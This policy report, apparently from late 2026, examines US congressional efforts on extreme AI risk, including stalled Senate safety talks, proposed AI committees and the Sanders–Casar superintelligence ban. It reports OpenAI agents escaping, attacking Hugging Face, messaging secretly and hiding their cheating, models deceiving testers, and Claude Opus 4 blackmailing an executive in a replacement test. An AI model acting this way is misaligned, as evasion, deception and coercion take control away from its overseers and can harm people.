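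Developers would have to disclose risks and how they reduce them. They would also have to report safety incidents and unsafe cases of recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves itself or builds new models without human direction. The aide said penalties could be civil or criminal depending on the violation, but Cantwell would work out enforcement with other senators as they turned the framework into one or more bills. Most of NIST's standards are voluntary, so Congress would probably have to put another part of the Commerce Department in charge of penalties.

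Cantwell's position had changed considerably in a few months. Earlier in 2026 she had cosponsored Todd Young's bill, which would make the government's AI testing office permanent but called only for voluntary testing standards. The framework goes beyond the catastrophic risks that Cruz described to cover children's use of AI, training for workers, AI in important decisions about people, and defenses against AI-powered cyberattacks. The extra subjects might attract more Democrats, but each one gives opponents another reason to vote against it.

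The libertarian Cato Institute's objection concerned state laws. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrode those laws. Cantwell has opposed preemption when the federal standard is too weak, so a deal is possible. Republicans could offer her mandatory audits in return for a single national rule, but they would have to accept much stricter regulation than most of them have supported.

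Cantwell found one Republican willing to put pressure on the White House, Mike Rounds, who wrote the bill behind the Pentagon's AGI committee. They wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also chairs a White House task force on superintelligence, and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the two senators wanted a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to cyber threats from AI.

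### Why nothing reached the floor

The talks went from promising to stalled in under three weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, including concerns Cantwell raised publicly.

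President Trump came out against new rules on September 14. He called the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Reuters took his remarks to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

Trump was right that the government already had considerable power, since the Commerce Department had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market in June. But officials used that power only after the models were on sale, and it did not require any company to test a model or report an escape. It also depended on a president who was willing to use it, and Trump had just dismissed the danger.

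House Speaker Mike Johnson thought warnings about the end of humanity were overstated and that companies worried about the pace of development could slow down by themselves. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on September 15. He warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China.

Johnson's warning about China applies to a moratorium, which the Senate negotiators were not proposing. Their bill could delay a model that failed to meet the duty of care, and some delays would help Chinese competitors. But most developers could keep working as long as they showed that they had taken precautions. Under self-regulation, a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A common legal duty would remove some of that pressure, at least among companies that sell in the United States.

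Senate Republican leaders were less hostile but doubted they had time for the bill. Thune still thought it was the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would get "any traction" with so much else going on. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote and pointed to other priorities. Little time was left before the November 3 election. Rozen reported that the House planned to meet for only one week before then and the Senate for three. But several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15, which suggests that time was not the only obstacle.

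The Senate lacked time to vote on a bill, but introducing one takes a senator only a few minutes. Nobody did, probably because the negotiators had not agreed. Cruz said on September 29 that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He and Klobuchar both said that the Commerce Committee would not act before the election. Cruz, frustrated by the delay, said that any markup would have to come in the lame-duck session.

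On the same day, AI executives signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The commitments gave reluctant Republicans a reason to wait and see whether the companies kept them. They also suited Johnson's and Trump's position better than a statute would have.

The November elections weakened the negotiating group, since Klobuchar is leaving the Senate and the two Republicans will lose control of the schedule. If the group does not finish in the lame-duck session, Thune and Cruz could continue with another Democrat in 2027, but Cantwell would probably decide whether the Commerce Committee took up their draft or hers.

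### Who should handle AI from January 2027

Several standing committees share responsibility for AI. The Commerce Committee oversees the government's AI testers, the Armed Services Committee handles military use, and the Homeland Security and Judiciary committees have held hearings on AI risks. A bill to test models for weapons knowledge, change hacking law and protect power grids could involve all four.

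Ben Ray Luján, the New Mexico Democrat who sponsored the TEST AI Act, wanted one panel to coordinate this work. On September 29 he called for a bipartisan select committee, a committee created for one subject (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea on November 19. Both men had cosponsored the 2023 Thune–Klobuchar bill.

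Hickenlooper made his proposal in a letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to lead the new Democratic majority. He wrote that the next leader needed a "day-one plan" for regulation, with support for outside evaluators, measures against cyber and biological risks, and rules to hold companies accountable. The select committee would complement the existing committees and have the power and resources to help the Senate keep pace with AI. He did not say whether it could write bills.

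He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, to keep AI from advancing beyond human control. In an interview three days earlier, he had compared frontier models to nuclear weapons and airplanes, which the government regulates closely, and doubted that AI needed "unlimited" self-improvement (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). He still wanted the United States to compete with China. A ban would be hard to write because AI already does some of the work of building new AI. Congress would have to decide how much human direction separates a programming tool from a system that improves itself.

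Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported on November 23 that the committee would consult a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation, while the existing committees kept overseeing the industry. Van Hollen planned to move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate without waiting for the joint committee. He also supported mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers. Like Hickenlooper, he wanted limits on recursive self-improvement, and he would ban the kind that could let AI agents evade shutdown. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

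The Senate can create a select committee by itself, although Republicans could filibuster the resolution. A joint committee also needs the House's agreement. Congress can set up either kind through a resolution that the president does not sign, so a new committee is one of the few steps on AI that Democrats could take without facing Trump's veto. The committee would not put any duty on companies, though, and Trump could still veto any bill it produced.

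Congress created a similar committee in 1946, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which, unusually for a joint committee, could send bills to both chambers. Its members became experts and passed major laws on nuclear technology. Critics came to think that it was too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee would also be tempted to get too close to its industry, because AI companies would have much of the expertise it needed.

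The main argument against a new committee is that it could slow legislation down. If it could write bills, it would have to agree on jurisdiction with the standing committees, whose chairs rarely give up authority willingly. Cantwell, for example, would regain the Commerce Committee with an AI framework ready and could see another panel take over the framework's most important parts. If the new committee could only hold hearings, the chairs would keep their powers, but it might produce advice rather than law, as Schumer's 2023 forums did. The new committee would also need time to hire staff.

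Schumer responded by working through the standing committees. His spokesperson told Giella that he had spent months preparing an AI agenda with their incoming Democratic chairs, so that they could "hit the ground running" in January with comprehensive legislation. Van Hollen compared the Senate's usual pace to a glacier's. By November 23, 16 Democratic senators supported Schumer and six supported Van Hollen, according to a tracker that Giella cited, while about 31 had not clearly taken a side. Van Hollen's supporters included Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley and Elissa Slotkin, who had all backed bills on extreme AI risk, but they also had other reasons to want a new leader.

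The debate was still early when Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described it on November 20. By December 4, Democrats were arguing that AI was developing so quickly that Congress had to act, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

From January 3, they will also be able to subpoena witnesses and documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that members have promised. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for speaker, has pledged to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and what he called "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department. That could complicate a safety law. The Senate draft, Cantwell's framework and the FRONTIER Act all rely on the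 Commerce Department, and Democrats who distrust its secretary may not want him to decide which models are safe.

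## The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also stop work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it. The other main bills on extreme AI risk would let companies keep building more capable systems if they met certain conditions.

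### How the sponsors came to a ban

Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, first became known on AI for warning about job losses and the growing wealth of technology companies. Earlier in 2026, Casar called on Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with working people (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). In March, Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That bill already cited experts' warnings of catastrophe.

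Sanders sought an international ban before a domestic one. After hosting American and Chinese scientists at the Capitol, he asked President Trump and President Xi in May to work toward a treaty banning superintelligence, according to *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, a release from his office. In a late 2025 statement announced by the Future of Life Institute, scientists and public figures had called for a prohibition until the technology was reliably safe and controllable and had public support.

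After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own systems and reported similar escapes. On August 10 Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to pause development. He reminded them that all three companies had promised to stop or delay work if their models became too dangerous, and said senators would act if they did not. But the promises left the companies a lot of discretion. Meta's, for example, applied only if a model "is assessed" to have reached a critical level of risk, so Meta could argue that none had.

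Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, almost three weeks before they introduced it. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also warned that people had used AI to create new viruses and might use it to develop biological weapons. When they introduced the bill, Sanders compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. He also saw a threat to democratic institutions and the financial system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

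The sponsors were therefore worried about both misuse and loss of control, but their case for a ban depends mostly on loss of control. They argue that companies that can't control their current models should not build more powerful ones. The July attack supports the claim that companies can't control their current models, but it doesn't establish that control will remain impossible, which is the assumption behind a permanent ban.

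### What the bill would ban

The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on September 3, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

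The bill they introduced on September 23 defines the first kind more narrowly, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The system must beat human performance, not just match it, and must do so in most domains or tasks. The definition of the second kind now mentions the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

Both versions are broader than Sanders's description of superintelligence on X as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". The bill's first definition does not require independence, so a program that could only answer questions would be illegal if its answers were good enough. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition requires autonomy as well as ability.

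The Sanders–Casar bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are abilities that the sponsors regard as steps toward superintelligence. Roll Call lists three of them:

- helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

Accounts differ on what would happen to a system with these traits. Roll Call reported that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems, while Stan described self-modification as a warning sign that officials would watch for. The September 3 summary suggests a way to reconcile the two, since officials would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities but the "destruction" of superintelligence. A developer whose model deceived people might then have to retrain it before selling it, while the developer of a superintelligent model would have to destroy it.

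### The pause and the new department

The pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. That much computing would cost about $7 million at $2.50 an hour for a chip that performs a quadrillion operations per second, so the pause would affect many companies besides the few largest.

Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs. Under the bill, a hospital could keep developing a small program that reads X-rays, but a laboratory that wanted to train a large general-purpose model to search for new drugs would have to wait.

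A long pause would slow progress considerably but not stop it, because companies could also keep improving models below the threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, then after two years a model using just under 10^25 operations could match one that needs almost 8 × 10^25 today.

According to Stan, the pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked AI could extend the pause by leaving jobs unfilled, while one who wanted the pause to end could quickly hire lenient officials and approve weak rules. Even a president with neither aim would need time to set up the department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and did not have a Senate-confirmed director until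 2013.

The department would have cabinet rank and a board of outside experts to advise it. It would monitor frontier systems from development through use. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

This goes further than the 2024 Romney framework, which would have required only notice before training. Early plans matter because a model can escape or attack other computers during testing, as OpenAI's did. An official who read a plan for a hacking test could insist on a stronger barrier between the models and the internet. Plans would be less useful for predicting what a new model could do, because developers often learn that only after training it.

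People who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means the government dissolves a company or takes away its right to do business.

Finally, the department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The summary also lists coordination with allies and export controls as ways to keep anyone else from building it.

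### Whether today's models would be illegal

On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Astra had reached roughly human level, as Brockman suggested, it arguably fit the definition in that day's summary, which included systems that only match humans. The later wording would make it easier for OpenAI to argue that Astra was legal.

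The answer would still depend on which humans officials used for comparison. Suppose they tested a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beat the average adult at 70 of them but the best specialists at only 20. It would be superintelligent compared with the average adult but not compared with the specialists. The answer would also depend on which tasks were on the list, since translation, coding and exam questions favor the model, while long projects and unfamiliar situations favor people. The best models of late 2026 could well beat the average adult at most of the tasks on such a list, and then the "permanent" ban would apply to products that millions of people already use.

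A model's ability to disempower humanity is even harder to test, because nobody can safely run the experiment. Officials would have to infer it from smaller tests of hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and self-copying. Based on the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers developments up to December 2025, this part of the definition would not have covered any model on sale at that time.

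The precursor traits are a bigger problem for existing products. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models gave novices this kind of help with weapons. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack and told one another that they were breaking their instructions. One of the two models involved was already on the market. Some models have also deceived testers in laboratory experiments. If the law counts the mere capacity to deceive, it would cover almost any chatbot, since one that can play a bluffing game or write a swindler's dialogue has that capacity.

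Self-modification could be read just as broadly. An AI agent slightly changes how it functions when it saves notes to guide its later work or writes itself a new software tool. The sponsors are presumably more concerned about a system that retrains itself or removes its own restrictions.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued in November that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This objection is strong if having a precursor trait makes a model illegal. Sanders and Casar justified the bill with examples of models deceiving people and evading control, so they could hardly deny that such models exist. The objection is much weaker if companies only have to remove the trait, as the summary suggests. But no developer knows how to train a model that reliably cannot deceive, so even that requirement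 could keep most frontier models off the market for years.

The new department, advised by its expert board, would be the natural body to decide these cases, but the pause is supposed to start before the department opens. Until then, prosecutors would have to decide whom to charge, and courts would have to interpret the definitions without agency rules.

### Whether the terms are too vague to enforce

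Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* described superintelligence as a term without a clear definition. That matters more in this bill than in one about testing, because people could go to prison for violating it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. An engineer can't always tell before training a model whether it will outperform people at 45% or 55% of mental tasks.

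Supporters reply that Congress shouldn't wait for a perfect definition. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an online petition, attributes one version of this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent.

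Yampolskiy's comparison works well for a system of advance approval. A statute doesn't have to define a "safe" drug, because a company submits its drug to regulators and waits for their answer. The comparison works less well for a crime that someone could commit unknowingly. The sponsors could reduce this problem by basing the prison terms on the charter. A developer can estimate in advance whether a training run will pass 10^25 operations, and it knows whether it has a charter. Experts in the department could then judge whether a model was superintelligent before anyone risked prosecution.

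### Whether one country should stop first

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the bill on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in a statement that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage and leave the dangers in place (ITIF, 2026). He also called many of the worst risks speculative, whereas the benefits of AI were "already tangible". He wanted safety research to proceed alongside the development of more capable systems.

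Some Democrats share the worry about China. In March, after Sanders proposed a moratorium on data centers, Mark Warner of Virginia called the idea "idiocy" because it "simply means China's going to move quicker", according to a news story that prorevnews (2026) excerpted.

Sanders replied that avoiding the most dangerous AI would take cooperation with China, and he compared this to nuclear arms control. He told Cappelletti (2026) that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had understood that he had to negotiate with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders thought the United States and China could do the same now. The bill came out during Xi's state visit to Washington, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi. Trump had just told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

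The comparison shows that bitter rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, but it offers less support for the bill's domestic pause. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty required both countries to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and allowed each to inspect the other. The United States had begun deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983 rather than giving up its own first. The Sanders–Casar bill would make American companies pause before China had agreed to anything.

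Biological weapons are a closer precedent. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and an international treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge weapons program. A country can therefore stop first and still get a treaty, but other countries may not comply with it if there are no inspections.

Inspectors could look for the large data centers and specialized chips that frontier training needs, which are harder to hide than a biology laboratory. But they would have to check how the chips were being used as well as count them, since the same chips can train a banned model or run a legal one. Their job would also get harder as better training methods reduced the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

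Sanders has some evidence that people in China share his concern. At his event at the Capitol, a Chinese scientist supported stopping superintelligence because nobody had a practical way to keep it safe, according to remarks published by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. Scientists don't set Chinese policy, but they could help negotiators agree on what to ban and how to check compliance.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for binding rules, but such rules can take many forms short of a pause, so it doesn't address the concern about China.

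A better reply is that Americans would be no safer if an American company built superintelligence first, if neither country can control what it builds. Castro's argument is strongest if the danger is uncertain and the lead brings large military and economic benefits. The disagreement over China is therefore partly about how likely loss of control is, and experts remain far apart on that question.

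Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, instead of banning it permanently, so that the world has time to prepare. The project's researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence forever. Although a future Congress could repeal the Sanders–Casar ban at any time, a law that set conditions for lifting the ban, as the late 2025 statement did, would give scientists a goal to work toward and might attract people who want superintelligence eventually.

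### Support, and what has happened since

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expected superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly, and did not think anyone should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe. He supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to a conditional ban than to the bill's permanent one.

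Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he did not endorse the ban, saying "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not describe that approach in his statement, but three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Such a deal would have both countries accept limits together, whereas the bill would have the United States start alone.

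The bill had almost no chance of passing in 2026. Cappelletti noted that the Republican Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules. Forkast, a news site, reported in September that the bill had no cosponsors and called it more of a "legislative marker" than a near-term threat to AI companies. No Republican appears to have cosponsored it since then, although Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon were both on the program of a conference on September 15.

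Sanders expected the criticism. He told Narativ, a news site, that he would rather people call him an alarmist than "somebody who fell asleep at the switch". Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives wanted Democrats running for president in 2028 to take up the ban. Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, had already endorsed a pause in September. Common Dreams reported that he had decided his July plan for a new AI regulator did not go far enough.

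Neither chamber appears to have held a hearing or a vote on the bill by early December, and it will lapse in January 2027. The Democratic victory in November makes a hearing more likely in the next Congress, but the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump would almost certainly veto it. Some Democrats closer to the party's center, including John Hickenlooper and Chris Van Hollen, have adopted part of the idea by proposing limits on AI that improves itself. Those limits would still let companies build systems that outperform people, as long as people directed the work.

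## How the sponsors found partners in the other party

The Sanders–Casar ban is unusual among the main proposals on extreme AI risk because no Republican has supported it. Most of the others began with a Republican and a Democrat who already worked together, often on the same committee. Some of these sponsors had also heard witnesses warn that AI might escape human control, and advocacy groups encouraged sponsors in both parties.

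### Shared committees and technical training

Hawley and Blumenthal have worked together on AI since they led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology in 2023, and they continued to do so after control of the Senate switched parties. In July 2025, two months before their testing bill, they introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies for using their creative work without permission. The bill followed a Judiciary subcommittee hearing where Hawley accused the companies of "the largest intellectual property theft in American history", according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), from Hawley's office.

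Obernolte and Trahan's seats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee gave them a practical reason to negotiate.

Shared committee service explains less about how the senators behind the 2024 framework came together. Reed and King served together on Armed Services, but King is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, so that connection did not cross party lines. Romney had a closer link to Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who had led a subcommittee with him and later joined the group.

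Lieu, Obernolte and Beyer have technical training that few other members share. Lieu majored in computer science and Obernolte has a master's degree in AI. Beyer, a former car dealer, began studying for a master's in machine learning in his seventies. Their training helps explain why they took up the subject, but not how they chose their partners. Lieu and Obernolte led the House's AI task force together in 2024, but in July 2026 they introduced separate bills on the same day, each with other partners.

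The sponsors' backgrounds fit a pattern in Congress. The most effective lawmakers specialize in subjects that combine their earlier careers, districts' concerns and committee seats, according to Democracy Journal's *Revitalizing Political Leadership*.

Members have also tried to create new forums for working across parties. Solender reported in September 2026 that Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party won the House. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, the Virginia Democrat who had supported Obernolte and Trahan's draft, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, partly to start work on a federal framework.

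### The June 2025 hearing on China

On June 25, 2025, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Members of both parties also asked about AI that its makers could not control (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, hearing transcript, 2025).

Two of the three witnesses raised the danger in their opening statements. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network described two races with China, one for commercial and military advantage and one toward superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time". He asked Congress to create a classified program to test AI for loss of control and for use as a weapon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment in which the company's Claude Opus 4 model worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model had access to emails implying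 that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. Clark stressed that this was an extreme test, but said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight an army of machines. He argued that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He already had a Republican partner on China policy in the committee's chair, John Moolenaar of Michigan. The two introduced a bill the same day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models.

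Nathaniel Moran, who later cosponsored the shutdown bill, asked about AI that does its own research. He understood that such systems would soon write their own rules, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". He asked how the United States could use this ability while keeping China from getting it, and what line China must not cross. Beall replied that he thought the danger would start, in any country, once a system could build its own successors. Moran agreed that this was "a critical red line", then returned to the need to win the race.

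The exchange shows that Moran was thinking about loss of control 13 months before he and Lieu introduced their bill. It doesn't show how the two men came to work together, since Lieu was not at the hearing. Beall later endorsed the bill.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, questioned whether winning the AI race would be enough. She asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of its own AI, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She ran out of time and requested written answers. An American lead would not protect Americans from an escaped Chinese system or an escaped American one.

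Other members' views did not divide neatly by party. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether he should worry about the blackmail experiment. Clark told him not to, because American companies study such behavior and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said it could, and that such hidden behavior is very hard to detect. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, but he also worried that too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

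Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory outside checks. Clark thought this was too early because experts first had to agree on the tests. By June 2026, Khanna had replaced Krishnamoorthi as the committee's senior Democrat (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, 2026).

### Different reasons for supporting one bill

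Partners often support the same bill out of different concerns. Hawley's complaints about AI largely concern the power of big technology companies. When he introduced the copyright bill with Blumenthal, he said these companies were "robbing the American people blind." That distrust also gives him a reason to support government testing, since a senator who thinks companies lie about copyright is unlikely to trust their safety reports.

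Lieu and Moran also explained their bill differently. In the announcement from Lieu's office, Lieu spoke "as a computer science major" about systems that go rogue, while Moran called human control a matter of "stewardship". In his op-ed, Lieu promoted the bill by describing its sponsors as a conservative Republican and a progressive Democrat.

Their supporters disagreed even more about how AI should develop. Beall wanted a shutdown duty so that American companies could move faster. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called the power to deactivate dangerous systems "a national security necessity". ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence and welcomed the bill as a step. All of them could support it because it would require an off switch but leave open how powerful AI should become.

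A coalition like this is at risk once a bill has to settle a question its members disagree on, which for Obernolte and Trahan was whether states could set stricter rules.

Sanders appeals to Republicans by citing Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms control talks, as he did to Cappelletti. He asks conservatives to see a treaty with China as part of their tradition, but many of them became interested in AI because they wanted to beat China.

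### Help from advocacy groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation has praised bills led by members of both parties. Its president, Brad Carson, called the Hawley–Blumenthal bill "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability in the group's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The group later endorsed the Lieu–Moran bill, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. Such support can reassure a member that a bill is not just the other party's project, although the group gives up very little by offering it.

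Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed Lieu and Moran's bill and said they "deserve credit" for acting before a crisis. He also said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit", but he did not endorse their bill.

ControlAI also meets lawmakers directly. It reports on its website that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 US members of Congress and staff on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gave different figures in March: 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. If each office belonged to a different member, the group had reached about one in six members of Congress.

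These are ControlAI's own counts, and they measure contact rather than agreement. A meeting with a junior aide may count as much as one with a senator. The group also says more than 110 British lawmakers have joined a coalition that recognizes superintelligence as a national security threat. That is better evidence of persuasion because those lawmakers took a position.

What ControlAI asks for goes far beyond the bill it endorsed. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent agency that would:

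- license companies before they train a model with more than 10^25 operations;
- license data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which takes only about 100 chips that each perform a quadrillion;
- license the applications that companies build on approved models;
- ban superintelligence, and AI that improves other AI.

The proposal seems designed to appeal to both parties. Commissioners would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. The text includes a promise to protect "our warfighters" and a statement that the American people "must stay in control".

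AI companies lobby members too. OpenAI contacted congressional offices on September 9, 2026, to urge them to act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, listed mandatory national safety requirements among the company's goals. A Republican who distrusts advocacy groups may find it easier to support rules that a leading company has requested. But a company can also use its access to shape the rules in its favor, which Hawley objected to at his hearing that month.

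### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought progressives, conservatives and AI safety advocates together in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event meant to persuade Congress to move faster. The institute had published 33 principles in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

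Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, spoke after him and also attacked the industry's power, saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Casar thought Congress was "closer than ever to breaking the dam" on AI protections (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

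Sanders and Bannon disagreed sharply over China. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" every part of the AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, and to cut off China's supply of American chips. Those policies would be hard to combine, because China would have less reason to accept inspections and limits from a country that was trying to shut it out of the technology.

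Trahan used her speech to defend the FRONTIER Act's choice of the Commerce Department to handle AI safety. She wanted the work done "out in the open", Roll Call reported, and not inside the national security agencies. Republicans who see AI mainly as a security problem might prefer those agencies.

The event showed that criticism of AI companies can draw a crowd from both ends of the political spectrum, but it was less useful for finding votes. Bannon has influence with some Republican voters but no seat in Congress, and no Republican joined Sanders and Casar when they introduced their bill eight days later.

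### What a partnership can cost

A Republican who sponsors AI rules risks a conflict with Trump. Axios reported that the White House was already warning that regulation could hurt innovation when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill in September 2025. A year later Trump called the danger a hoax. Hawley avoided a direct confrontation. He told Roll Call he was glad the administration was already doing some informal testing and wanted to "firm it up". Thom Tillis contradicted the president more openly, but he was retiring and did not have to worry about a primary.

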